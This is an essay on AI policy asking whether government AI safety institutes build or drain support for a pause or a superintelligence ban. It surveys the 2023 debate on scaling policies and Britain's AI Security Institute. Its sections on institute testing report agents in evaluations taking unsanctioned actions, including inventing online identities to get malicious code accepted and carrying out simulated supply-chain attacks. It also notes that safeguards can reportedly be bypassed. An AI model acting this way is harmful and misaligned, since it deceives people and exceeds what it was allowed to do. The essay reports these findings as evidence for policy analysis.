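# Do AI Safety Institutes Build or Drain Support for a Pause and Other Long-Term Measures?

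## The institutes, the long-term measures, and what counts as support

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. Britain launched the first in November 2023, and the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and the European Union soon set up their own. Some have since changed their names; the British one is now the AI Security Institute. Most cannot stop a company from training or releasing a model. Some scientists, campaigners and legislators want governments to go much further and call for a global pause or a ban on superintelligence. A pause would halt development of more capable AI for a time or until certain conditions hold. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all tasks. They fear that humans could permanently lose control of such systems, or go extinct.

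Someone who wants a global pause has to decide whether the institutes are worth any effort. They could defend an institute's budget, lobby for it to have legal powers or take a job there, or they could ignore it and campaign for the pause directly. The campaign group ControlAI, which wants a ban on superintelligence, has proposed turning the British institute into an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards, so it evidently thinks a testing body can become something stronger. Others suspect that the institutes absorb the pressure, talent and attention that a ban would need.

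### What an institute does

Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024), in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, describe the institutes as usually publicly funded bodies that help governments understand AI risks and evaluate the safety of models. Evaluation requires access to the models, which the British institute gets through voluntary agreements with developers. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), the AI minister told Parliament in July that the institute receives recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

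The kind of access matters too. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, distinguishes black-box access, where testers only send prompts and read the replies, from white-box access, where they can also examine the model's inner workings. The American institute, which was called CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) for most of 2026, has said that developers often give it versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Testers want these versions because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out.

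The institutes also test AI models. In an early account of its approach, the British AI Safety Institute described studies of how much a model adds to what a bad actor could do without it. It also described tests of agents, which are AI systems that make longer plans and use tools such as web browsers with little supervision. eWeek reports that in a July 2026 exercise, the institute's staff ran 122 cyber tests over four days and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried and failed to slip malicious code into a real open-source project, inventing online identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it. The testers had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the figures are a poor guide to ordinary use.

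The institute reports its findings to the developer, which may or may not fix the problems, and makes only some of them public. techUK (2024), a trade association, said the British institute would keep its detailed methods confidential to prevent manipulation, and would publish selected results with limits on proprietary or security-sensitive material. Some of the published findings are blunt. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute announced that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that other organisations depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models.

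Staff also advise ministers. The British institute's chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Its directors can write to the prime minister themselves, as de Zoete and Burnikell did in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

The institutes normally have no power to compel companies to act. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of a legal right of access to models, of mandatory incident reporting and of powers to restrict or halt deployment. If the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe, nothing guarantees that the company will act. Even access can be uncertain. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test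 latest AI models, minister says* cites reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers, though testing of the latest models had resumed by October. Transformer writes that nobody in the US federal government or at the leading companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. The EU's AI Office is the exception, since the AI Act lets it demand information from developers and impose sanctions.

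### From a conditional pause to a treaty

Long-term measures are policies that aim to prevent extinction or permanent loss of control. The mildest is a conditional pause, in which developers carry on until a model reaches a stated level of danger on agreed tests, then stop until they can show they have dealt with the risk. Supporters like that nobody has to give up what they are doing today.

According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the Commons committee has asked for a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause high-risk training, prohibit deployment and suspend services. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, and the institute would supply technical evidence.

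Licensing is more demanding because developers need permission before they start. Under the plan ControlAI offers to any country, applicants would have to present shutdown procedures for systems that pose unacceptable risks. Cloud providers and data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s (calculations per second) would also need a licence and have to track their hardware and check who their customers are.

Barnett and Scher (2025) go further in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards extinction as a likely result of the present course. They want governments to first build an "Off Switch", by which they mean the laws, technology and institutions for stopping dangerous AI work worldwide. They then want a pause of months to years, followed by a moratorium that might last decades.

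Much of their plan depends on computer chips. Training advanced AI takes many chips, which are easy to detect in large numbers, and few companies help make them. If monitoring turned up something suspicious, inspectors could visit the site. Barnett and Scher concede that better algorithms could reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs, and that more countries could learn to make their own. They also think the United States could pause alone for a while if it had a large enough lead over China, but that otherwise China would have to pause too.

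The most restrictive measure is a permanent prohibition. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) reports that more than 70 British MPs and peers have urged the prime minister to support a law against developing superintelligence and to seek an international agreement preventing its creation.

| Measure | What a state needs | What a testing institute already supplies |
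|---|---|---|
| Conditional pause | Agreed tests and danger levels; a regulator that can order a stop | The tests, and advice on where to set the levels |
| Licensing | A licensing office, hardware tracking, customer checks | Some of the expertise for judging applications |
| Short-term pause | Control over large data centres; probably an agreement with China | Evidence on which systems are dangerous |
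| Long moratorium or treaty ban | Chip monitoring at home and abroad, inspectors, an agreed response to violations | Skilled people, but few of the tools |

Testing a model takes different skills from counting chips or inspecting a data centre, so an institute could do its own job very well and still leave the state little better able to enforce a treaty. It might still help with persuasion. Barnett and Scher call broad buy-in from key decision makers the most difficult hurdle to building an Off Switch, and those decision makers might take notice of test results.

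### Four kinds of support

"Support" for a pause can mean public opinion, backing from legislators and officials, the people and money campaigns have, or the state's ability to carry it out. A gain in one may come with a loss in another.

In the United States in November 2026, for example, public anxiety about AI was growing while the state's means of checking AI systems fell behind. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites polling in which four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. It also reports that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. That same month, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) described a federal testing centre with $10 million a year, no permanent head and no published research since the summer.

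People who favor safety rules in those polls may not want a global pause. Opinion also differs from salience, which is how much attention people give an issue relative to others. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important driver of the backlash in that month's elections, so many voters who were worried about AI were probably thinking more about other issues. As for legislators, he thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but he expects it would be hard to get the 67 Senate votes and 290 House votes needed to override a presidential veto.

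### How an institute could raise support

An institute can build support most directly by producing evidence. Legislators can point to a specific test result, such as an agent inventing false identities to get its code accepted. If such evidence builds support, legislators and officials will cite the institute's findings when they argue for stopping something, and some of them will have changed their position since the findings came out. Citation alone is weak proof that the findings persuaded anyone, since people who have already made up their minds also look for good quotations.

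Warnings from an official body may persuade people whom campaigners' evidence does not. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* opposes making the British institute a regulator, to protect its standing as a trusted, independent technical body. ControlAI wants the institute to become a regulator. Both could have a point, because regulatory powers would let the institute act but might also make companies and ministers warier of what it tells them. We would have evidence that official credibility matters if a warning persuaded people when it came from the institute but not when it came from a campaigner.

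An institute also trains people. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, Britain's AI minister Narayan (2026) counts more than 100 technical specialists at the institute and argues that government cannot rely solely on the companies to assess the risks. He has also said, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, that Britain could extend this expertise into AI verification, which means checking that AI systems comply with rules. A treaty would need that skill, but for now the extension is only an ambition. If training specialists does support long-term measures, the institute's staff and tools will turn up in regulators, inspectorates and negotiating teams.

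Allies also count as support. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts bodies similar to Britain's institute in ten other countries, many of which had British help. *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports on an event in Parliament where speakers asked for both licensing of advanced AI and a legal footing for the institute. These speakers may have already feared superintelligence before they supported the institute. One would expect the opposite order, with people first defending or working with an institute and later joining the call for stronger measures.

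### How an institute could lower it

The simplest danger is that the institutes reassure people. When the British institute published its first report on trends in AI, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* quoted Narayan as saying that it "shows how seriously the UK takes the responsible development of AI". A busy reader could conclude that someone is taking care of the problem. Yet techUK explained in 2024 that the institute does not intend its tests to label systems "safe" or "unsafe", and the institute calls them early warnings. If such announcements reassure people, worry about AI or its salience will drop after them even though the systems have become no safer.

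An institute may also divert staff and money from campaign groups. A researcher who joins the civil service cannot also run a campaign, and the AI Security Institute advertises more than £15 million in grants that may attract others. But taxpayers fund the institute, so it takes nothing directly from campaign donors. *AI Safety Institutes* mentions top researchers whom the institute hired from large AI companies, and few of them would probably have become campaigners. Showing a real loss would require evidence that campaign groups are losing staff, applicants or donors to the institutes.

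Capture means that a body comes to serve the companies or politicians it depends on. British testers depend on companies for models, and American ones have come under closer political control. Associated Press reports that officials at the American centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, and that critics fear its findings could be altered or muted. Others told Associated Press that being closer to the president might bring the centre prominence and funds. A captured body would publish flattering findings on time and delay, soften or withhold unwelcome ones. Transformer writes that the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments in June, which makes it hard for outsiders to check for this pattern.

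Finally, an institute can give ministers an excuse for refusing stronger measures. Mohanty and Bharadwaj presented something similar as an advantage for India, where national testing capacity "could help counteract burdensome regulation". In Britain, IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports Narayan's position that ministers would consider legislation if the voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public adequately. A sign of this route would be ministers naming the institute when they turn down a stronger measure. eWeek's account of Narayan's evidence in July comes close, because he said that legislation might come eventually while noting that the institute already had access to models. But governments have other excuses. In a Commons exchange recorded by Westminster Brief, an MP asked whether voluntary commitments through the institute were enough for a threat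 to human existence, and the minister answered by listing regulations that already apply to AI.

### The missing comparison

Any of these signs would suggest that a route is open, but we still couldn't tell whether an institute had raised or lowered support overall, because we can't observe the same country without one. Britain has the oldest institute and more than 70 parliamentarians who want a ban. The institute may have made their position respectable, or there might be twice as many of them if ministers had no institute to point to. AI agents also broke into outside companies' systems during tests in the summer of 2026, which would have alarmed MPs with or without an institute.

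Comparing countries does not remove the difficulty. Governments tend to set up institutes because they are already worried about AI, so countries that have one would probably show more support for strong measures even if the institute had no effect. Following one country over time has a similar problem, since the AI models, the incidents and the people in office all change at the same time.

Timing makes the institutes' effect even harder to measure. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that change can come slowly, with short spurts of legislative activity in between. Such a spurt may open a policy window, which is a brief period, often after a shock, when a measure that had been politically impossible can pass. An institute's staff might look irrelevant to a pause for years and then matter a great deal in one week, and someone who measured their effect the month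 before would miss it.

Survey experiments come closest to a fair comparison. Researchers can tell a random half of their respondents about a small measure and see whether that half becomes more or less keen on a large one. This works for stated opinion, but researchers cannot assign institutes to parliaments at random, and a survey experiment cannot show what happens to a campaign's staff and a state's inspectors over ten years. Evidence about those kinds of support has to come from particular cases.

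## The dispute of 2023 over scaling policies and a pause

In autumn 2023, people who all thought AI might cause a catastrophe argued over how much to ask for. Some wanted companies to promise that they would stop if their models became too dangerous. Others wanted everyone to stop immediately and feared that such promises would make this less likely. The smaller measure in this dispute came from companies rather than a government institute, but much the same arguments apply to the institutes. The people involved also made predictions, several of which we can now check.

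### How it started

In March 2023, thousands of scientists and businesspeople signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asking AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months. That September, METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, proposed an alternative in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. Each developer would adopt a scaling policy, its own promise to add safeguards or stop if its models reached stated levels of dangerous capability.

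METR gave the example of a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. Before releasing it, the developer would have to be able to stop users from getting this help. It would also need security strong enough to keep anyone from stealing the model, and would train no more models with the same ability until that security was in place. METR thought the safeguards for some abilities, such as automating AI research, might take so long to develop that a company would have to pause indefinitely.

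Anthropic had released its own scaling policy a week earlier, and METR could soon point to a speech on responsible scaling by Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary. METR called the policies a first step. Companies would try out the tests and safeguards, and governments could later adopt the practices and hire the people involved. Some sympathetic readers worried that METR would seem to be offering the policies as a substitute for regulation or an immediate global pause. METR responded on 26 October, within a month of publication, by editing its post to say that it did not intend the policies to replace regulation.

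Meanwhile the campaigner Holly Elmore was leading protests at Meta's office in San Francisco. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023) recounts her view that people who wanted a pause should take their case to the public. Alexander was reporting on a written debate that Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism had organised among people worried about AI. The participants disagreed about what a pause was, and the organisers found nobody to defend the six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter calling for it. Alexander thought people had signed it as a compromise, to show support for one or another stronger position. The six-month pause, supposedly a radical demand, was therefore also a small measure standing in for larger ones.

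One problem with a six-month pause was that chips would keep improving during it, so companies could afterwards make one large jump in capability instead of several small ones that researchers could study along the way. The most careful companies would also be the most likely to pause, and they would fall behind the others.

### A pause with conditions

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who had helped draft its scaling policy, argued that such a policy was the workable way to pause. He reasoned that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some idea of when it should end. They could write the condition for ending it into a scaling policy and get companies, and then governments, to adopt it.

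In the scenario he described, companies would first promise to stop at certain levels of capability. For a while, tests could show that their models were too weak to take control from humans, so nobody would yet have to prove that a stronger model was safe. Governments would see the promises working and turn them into law. By the time models became strong enough to be a threat, the law would require developers to show that they understood what was going on inside their models. Developers who could not show this would have to stop and work on understanding their models instead.

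Hubinger thought companies would accept a scaling policy more readily than an immediate pause because they would be giving up models they did not yet have. People who doubted that AI would ever become dangerous enough to trigger the policy's limits could accept it too. He also thought governments were good at dealing with industries where most firms follow a standard and a few do not. Someone who wanted a permanent stop could also support a scaling policy, but with conditions that no company could meet.

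A defender of the open letter replied that a company deciding for itself when it is safe to continue is under the same competitive pressure that made it hurry. The defender argued that outsiders should make that decision and that nobody should assume in advance that the pause will end.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, wanted a pause but was afraid of getting a bad one. He disclosed in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He put the risk that AI with the wrong goals would run the world at between 10% and 90% if developers built it soon and on the present course. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause now and stop making new models, as well as more of the chips and algorithms that drive progress.

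But a campaign for this might instead lead only some countries to pause, while researchers moved to others. Governments might ban large training runs but leave companies free to improve everything else, then lift the ban because nothing bad had happened and the campaigners seemed to have raised a false alarm. Progress could then be faster than if nobody had paused.

Karnofsky thought an American law against training runs larger than the largest current ones would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first, if the public broadly supported it. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if it was patchily enforced and the next president would probably cancel it. He had little confidence in either judgement, but they suggest that he saw public support as determining whether a pause is worth having, as well as helping to get it adopted.

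He preferred scaling policies partly because more people could agree to them. Someone who thinks the danger is remote, or that safety research will keep up, or that beating other countries matters most, can still accept that certain test results would justify stopping. Once people agree that a pause might be necessary, they can argue about when to pause.

Paul Christiano, whom METR credited with much of the thinking behind scaling policies, wanted regulation as well. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) he wrote that voluntary action was not enough and that a sufficiently competent state would already be regulating. He expected scaling policies to help because outsiders could read them, see where they fell short and press for something better. He would have had serious doubts about the policies if he had thought they would make regulation harder. He added that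 he was no policy expert and relied partly on the impressions of people who knew more.

Christiano estimated that very good scaling policies could reduce the risk about tenfold. When a critic challenged the figure, Christiano explained that he was also assuming international regulation. The estimate therefore depends on voluntary promises having already led to regulation, which makes it a weaker argument for the promises alone than it first seems.

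### Brakes before a pause

Alexander places Thomas Larsen and David Manheim in a separate camp, which wanted to build up a regulator. Larsen worked at the Center for AI Policy, which was drafting American legislation. He wanted the government to be able to see what companies were building and to stop them if necessary, but he did not call for an immediate pause. The government would track advanced chips, protect whistleblowers and license the most capable models. In an emergency, the regulator could order an immediate halt, which the president and later Congress would have to confirm.

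Larsen used simple arithmetic to show why this needs a permanent body. He supposed that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous model by a factor of about 2.5 each year, while the computing power available to companies grows about fourfold. Together these bring a company ten times closer to the danger point every year. On these figures, a state that allows unsupervised use of computers up to a certain size would have to lower that limit about sixteenfold in three years (2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 ≈ 15.6), so a limit fixed in statute would soon be useless.

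This is a good argument for near-term institutions because it does not depend on them persuading anyone. Even if the whole country wanted a pause, somebody would still have to count the chips and revise the limit. The argument is weaker for the current institutes, which mostly test models.

One objection was that everything depends on how good the regulator is. Companies might capture it, or it might fail to tell safe projects from dangerous ones. Alexander thought regulators usually err towards caution. He cited the American approval process for medicines, which he thought keeps most of them safe but costs so much that few new ones appear. Someone who fears extinction might welcome excessive caution, but it would be of little use if an AI could deceive the regulator or was dangerous even to test.

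### Reassurance, vague tests and the wrong law

Supporters of scaling policies knew the policies might look sufficient. Karnofsky wrote that governments might refrain from regulating, or might simply copy the companies' policies into law. He thought the risk was fairly low, because legislators would treat the companies' promises as a minimum if the public demanded more, and the promises were better than nothing if it did not. Christiano disliked the name "responsible scaling policy" because he thought a company running even a 1% risk of human extinction was hardly responsible. A commenter on his essay argued that companies would lobby governments to enforce the companies' own framework, which would create a perception of safety and let them keep building.

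Critics also doubted the tests. Hubinger had written that careful work could reliably establish whether a model was capable of something dangerous. One critic answered that people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release, for example by giving it tools or having it reason in steps, so a test before release may miss what it can do. Hubinger conceded that he had probably overstated his claim, but he still thought the problem was manageable.

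Mikhail Samin argued in *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* (2023) that AI rules are easy to pass for reasons other than extinction, and that such rules can make later ones harder to pass. Suppose legislators decide that the problem is chatbots that help people make biological weapons, or that users can trick into breaking their own rules. If the companies spend billions and fix both problems, they will have met every legal condition for building a far more dangerous system.

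The advocates would have to go back to the same politicians and explain that they had been worried about something else all along. They would need to reopen a law that others had come to defend for its original purpose, and this time the companies would oppose them. Samin thought advocates should explain the extinction risk at the start and let legislators design rules around it. He later added notes saying that he had changed his mind on some of this and that the essay no longer fully represents his views.

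A commenter on Samin's essay defended imperfect rules with a rough calculation. It assumed an 80% chance that AI develops slowly enough for ordinary regulation to help, in which case regulation works half the time. Regulation never works if AI develops fast, so its overall chance of success is 40%. A strategy aimed at fast development might have a 5% chance at either speed. On these invented numbers, ordinary regulation is more likely to succeed whenever the chance of slow development is above 10%. But the calculation treats the two strategies as independent, and Samin argued that passing ordinary rules could reduce the chance of passing the necessary ones later. Comparing the strategies would require an estimate of that effect, which neither Samin nor the commenter gave.

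### Asking for less than you want

A modest request gives opponents less to attack. Some people who worked on AI safety worried that if they publicly called for a pause, opponents could cite it whenever they asked for something smaller and say that they really wanted to destroy a leading American industry. Requiring a company to report what it is doing is much harder to argue against. One defender of scaling policies compared this with climate change, where endorsing the end of capitalism would not help scientists even if ending it would cut emissions.

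Samin thought that this kind of tact could do more harm than good. In his view, politicians can follow an argument about extinction, and it gives them a reason to put AI above the many other things people want from them. If an advocate talks only about other harms, politicians who later learn from a newspaper what he really believes have good reason to distrust him. The advocate may also have to rely on arguments he does not understand. Samin had come across a campaign group's page claiming that criminals would probably use AI to hack literally everything and bring down society. He thought a security expert would have told any politician who asked that the group did not know what it was talking about. The group changed the page after he raised this.

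The debate confused two reasons experts had for not calling for a pause. Campaigners objected to experts who thought a pause was the best policy but kept quiet because it was unlikely to happen, not to those who opposed a pause because they thought it would go badly. If enough experts stay silent about a policy they favour because it seems unlikely, politicians never learn what the experts would choose, which helps keep the policy unlikely.

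Karnofsky and Christiano did well by this standard. Both said publicly that a well-enforced global pause would reduce the risk more than scaling policies would, and Karnofsky said he did not want people to think he opposed a pause because he wasn't campaigning for one. But they said this in long essays for people who already followed the subject. A minister who heard only the phrase "responsible scaling" would probably have found the message more reassuring. Staff at a government institute are in a harder position, because civil servants usually cannot publish an essay saying they would prefer a much stronger policy than the one they work on.

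### Too early or too late

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a pause would be most valuable when AI was improving extremely fast. He worried that campaigning for one too early might spoil the chance of getting people to agree to it then.

Supporters of a pause answered that nobody can time one, and that the public needs to know about the idea in advance. After serious damage from an AI system, people may demand a pause if they have already heard that it would prevent such damage, but otherwise they may demand something else. Supporters also argued that governments would not pause until AI became a much more prominent issue, so early campaigning mostly prepares for that moment.

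They also quoted Hubinger, who had written in 2022 that influence grows with use. He cited research showing that American presidents who get laws through Congress tend to find it easier to pass more, so it makes little sense to save political capital for one big occasion. He had used the point to argue for early, achievable wins like scaling policies. It supports that approach better than it supports a pause campaign, because the research was about winning, and someone who asked for a pause in 2023 was almost certain to lose.

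Shulman and his critics may also have had different activities in mind. Explaining to the public what a pause is probably uses up little goodwill, but pressing legislators to vote for one before they are ready may use up a good deal. A movement could spend years explaining the idea to the public while asking parliaments for smaller things, although it would then have to address Samin's point about being open with legislators.

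### What Anthropic promised and what it dropped

According to Alexander, Manheim concluded after the debate that its participants disagreed mostly about what would happen and rarely about values. If Manheim was right, later events should have changed some minds.

Anthropic's scaling policy is the obvious test. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed in 2023 to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records how the policy changed afterwards.

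| Date | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Replaced tests fixed in advance with a general argument that a model is far enough from the danger level. A model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided would lead to more testing, but no longer to stricter safeguards automatically |
| March 2025 | Dropped its promise to define the tests for each new level before building models at the level below |
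| May 2025 | Excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the security standard for its third level |
| February 2026 | Dropped its general promise to pause alone, and kept two narrower promises that depend on competitors |

In 2023, Christiano had singled out two of these features for praise: the concrete test results that would trigger stricter safeguards, and the requirement to define the fourth level before going beyond the third. Anthropic had removed both by the end of March 2025, almost a year before the change that made the news. It gave reasons for each revision, chiefly that fixed tests went out of date, and some of these reasons are sensible. But together the revisions made it harder for an outsider to say when the company would have to stop.

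Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations involving what it calls highly capable models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. It does not promise to stop in a close race with a careless competitor, the situation that campaigners for a pause fear most. Anthropic had released three further versions by the end of May 2026, according to its list of versions.

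This outcome strongly favours the people who said in 2023 that a company would not keep a promise to pause unilaterally. It doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if the promise had required a pause, but the company decided beforehand not to be bound by it. Anthropic's explanation also resembles theirs, since it now argues that if one developer stops and others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

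Karnofsky denies that this was a failure of the original plan. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and pushed for the change for about a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He wanted companies to work harder on safeguards, and he wanted practices that governments could later adopt. METR's 2023 proposal partly supports him. It suggested that a company might continue if others were racing ahead, provided that it openly told its staff, board and government that doing so was no longer safe.

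Other supporters had promised more. The first commenter on Karnofsky's post says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that he should hold the company to the thresholds. Hubinger's argument that scaling policies were a better kind of pause also makes little sense unless the company would actually pause. The critics were responding to what they had heard, and they were right about that.

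Anthropic lost credibility as a result. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), many outsiders who follow the matter closely think the company broke its commitments, and some now say that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. One side had warned of this, but it happened in an unexpected way. Samin had worried about advocates who say less than they believe, whereas here people had described a modest measure as stronger than it was. The evidence covers only a fairly small group of close observers, who had read the policy and remembered what people said about it. We don't know whether legislators or the public lost any trust.

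The loss may even help the campaign for stronger measures, because advocates can cite the public failure of a small measure as a reason to adopt a larger one. Karnofsky wrote that regulators might conclude from the change that company promises mean little, or that they cannot leave safety to the companies, and he thought both were largely true. By autumn 2026, AI companies were themselves proposing ways to slow development.

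Scaling policies did achieve something in the meantime. Karnofsky credits Anthropic's policy with getting many parts of the company to work on filters to stop its models from helping to make chemical and biological weapons. In announcing version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) also reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, much as METR had hoped. The commenter on Karnofsky's post disputes the value of the filters and thinks anyone can get around the protections on practically any model with about ten hours' effort. If Karnofsky is right, his example supports scaling policies as a way to improve safeguards, but it is little evidence that they bring a pause closer.

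### The trouble with thresholds

The hope that test results would bring people together also went largely unmet. Under the plan, when a model crossed a known threshold, the company would add safeguards and then use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Anthropic now says it was much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

Biological weapons are its main example. Anthropic's models began passing most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. It switched on stricter safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution. But answering questions about viruses does not prove that a model could help a beginner make one, so the company could not show that the risk was high either. Even a long laboratory trial that it supported gave ambiguous results. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models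 are already available.

Karnofsky calls this a grey zone and expects it to last a long time. He thinks a company that paused there would look alarmist and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire people. He also admits that at Anthropic he felt enormous pressure to find that a model had not crossed one of the higher lines, because declaring that it had would have obliged the company to pause or slow down. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls.

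All this strongly supports the critics who called the thresholds vague. It also matters a good deal for the institutes, which are supposed to raise support by producing evidence too. If their results are as uncertain as Anthropic's, a minister who wants to wait can always say that the evidence is inconclusive. Government testers do not lose sales when a model fails, so they should feel less of the pressure that Karnofsky describes. They might feel more if a failed test automatically stopped a national champion from training its next model.

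Cyber tests may be easier to interpret than biological ones. In the British institute's exercise in July 2026, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project, which showed without a year-long trial that it would do such a thing. Christiano had expected stronger signs of danger to appear before any catastrophe, and events like this fit his prediction better than the biological tests do. A few clear incidents might help an institute influence legislators more than a threshold would.

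It is harder to say whether scaling policies falsely reassured anyone in government. Anthropic complains that governments have acted slowly, but it says this is because their attention shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. Nobody in this dispute has named a minister who rejected a pause because companies had scaling policies. Survey experiments can test whether small measures reassure people in general, but events since 2023 have done little to confirm or refute the prediction that scaling policies would falsely reassure governments.

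### From company promises to state law

The supporters' best evidence is legislation. Anthropic points out that California, New York and the European Union now require or expect leading developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and GovAI describes the companies' policies as a foundation for these rules. Christiano and Karnofsky had predicted something similar.

In the United States, however, an ambitious bill came first. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 California enacted SB 53, a narrower law centered on published safety frameworks, and New York followed with its RAISE Act. Illinois then passed a law on audits in 2026, two years after the idea had failed in California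 and after the more modest laws had passed. This is what we would expect if small measures lead to larger ones. But the defeat of SB 1047 may also have made the later bills look moderate, or legislators may have grown more worried as AI improved. The sequence gives supporters of modest requests some encouragement, but we can't tell from it which of these explanations is right.

Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that much of the most promising legislation consisted of requirements to "have a scaling policy", while legislators had not come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause under stated conditions. An audit can reveal that a company has broken its own rules, but a state needs further powers to order the company to stop.

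Karnofsky also observed that legislators find it much easier to require what companies already do. If so, scaling policies can lead to laws about reporting and testing, because companies already do both. They are much less likely to lead to a law about pausing, because no company has paused under a scaling policy, and Anthropic now promises to pause only in narrow circumstances. An institute could face the same limit if it tests only what companies agree to have tested.

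Samin's prediction that early rules would get in the way of later ones has not come true so far. California's law did not stop New York or Illinois from passing theirs. This is only weak evidence against him, because the laws Anthropic lists explicitly address catastrophic risk, and he was worried about laws that do not mention it. A fairer test would be a state that regulated chatbots or deepfakes first and was then asked to address extinction risk.

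Shulman's worry remains mostly untested too. The defeat of SB 1047 did not stop California from acting a year later, so asking for a lot and losing need not ruin the next attempt. But SB 1047 was about safety plans and audits, and no American state has yet had to decide whether to stop AI development. We cannot know whether the campaigners of 2023 have made legislators more willing to consider stopping it or just tired of the idea.

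## Britain's AI Security Institute and the bill to prohibit superintelligence

Britain has the world's best-funded AI safety institute, and some British MPs and peers are campaigning to outlaw superintelligence. One of them introduced a bill to ban it in September 2026. Britain comes closer than any other country to a direct test of whether an institute helps or hinders such a campaign.

### From Bletchley Park to the AI Security Institute

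The institute began with a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak remembers them saying that the pace of progress had surprised even them. The government spent four months building a team to test AI models, then made it permanent on 2 November 2023, at the end of an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

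According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute would study everything from bias and misinformation to humans losing control of AI completely, a risk ministers considered extreme but very unlikely. They also spoke of giving the public "peace of mind".

Britain had no plans for an AI law at the time. Sunak did not want to rush into regulation before fully understanding the technology, according to the Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, and the leading companies agreed to give governments deeper access to their models. So the institute was part of a case for waiting to regulate from the day it opened. But Sunak's argument justifies waiting only until the institute understands the risks, after which it supports acting on the institute's findings.

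In February 2025 the government changed the AI Safety Institute's name to the AI Security Institute. It told the institute to stop working on bias and freedom of speech and concentrate on serious security risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The institute also continued its work on loss of control over AI. In July 2025 it launched a fund of more than £15 million for research on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as their designers intend. The science and technology department (DSIT), which runs the institute, announced the fund in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* and conceded there that today's methods of controlling AI would probably not be enough for more capable systems.

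Accounts of the institute's budget differ. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts government funding at £240 million in 2025 and annual spending at about £66 million. A New York Times report from May 2026, reprinted in The Indian Express, puts government backing at £360 million, perhaps because that figure covers a longer period. By either account, the British institute has several times as much money as its American counterpart.

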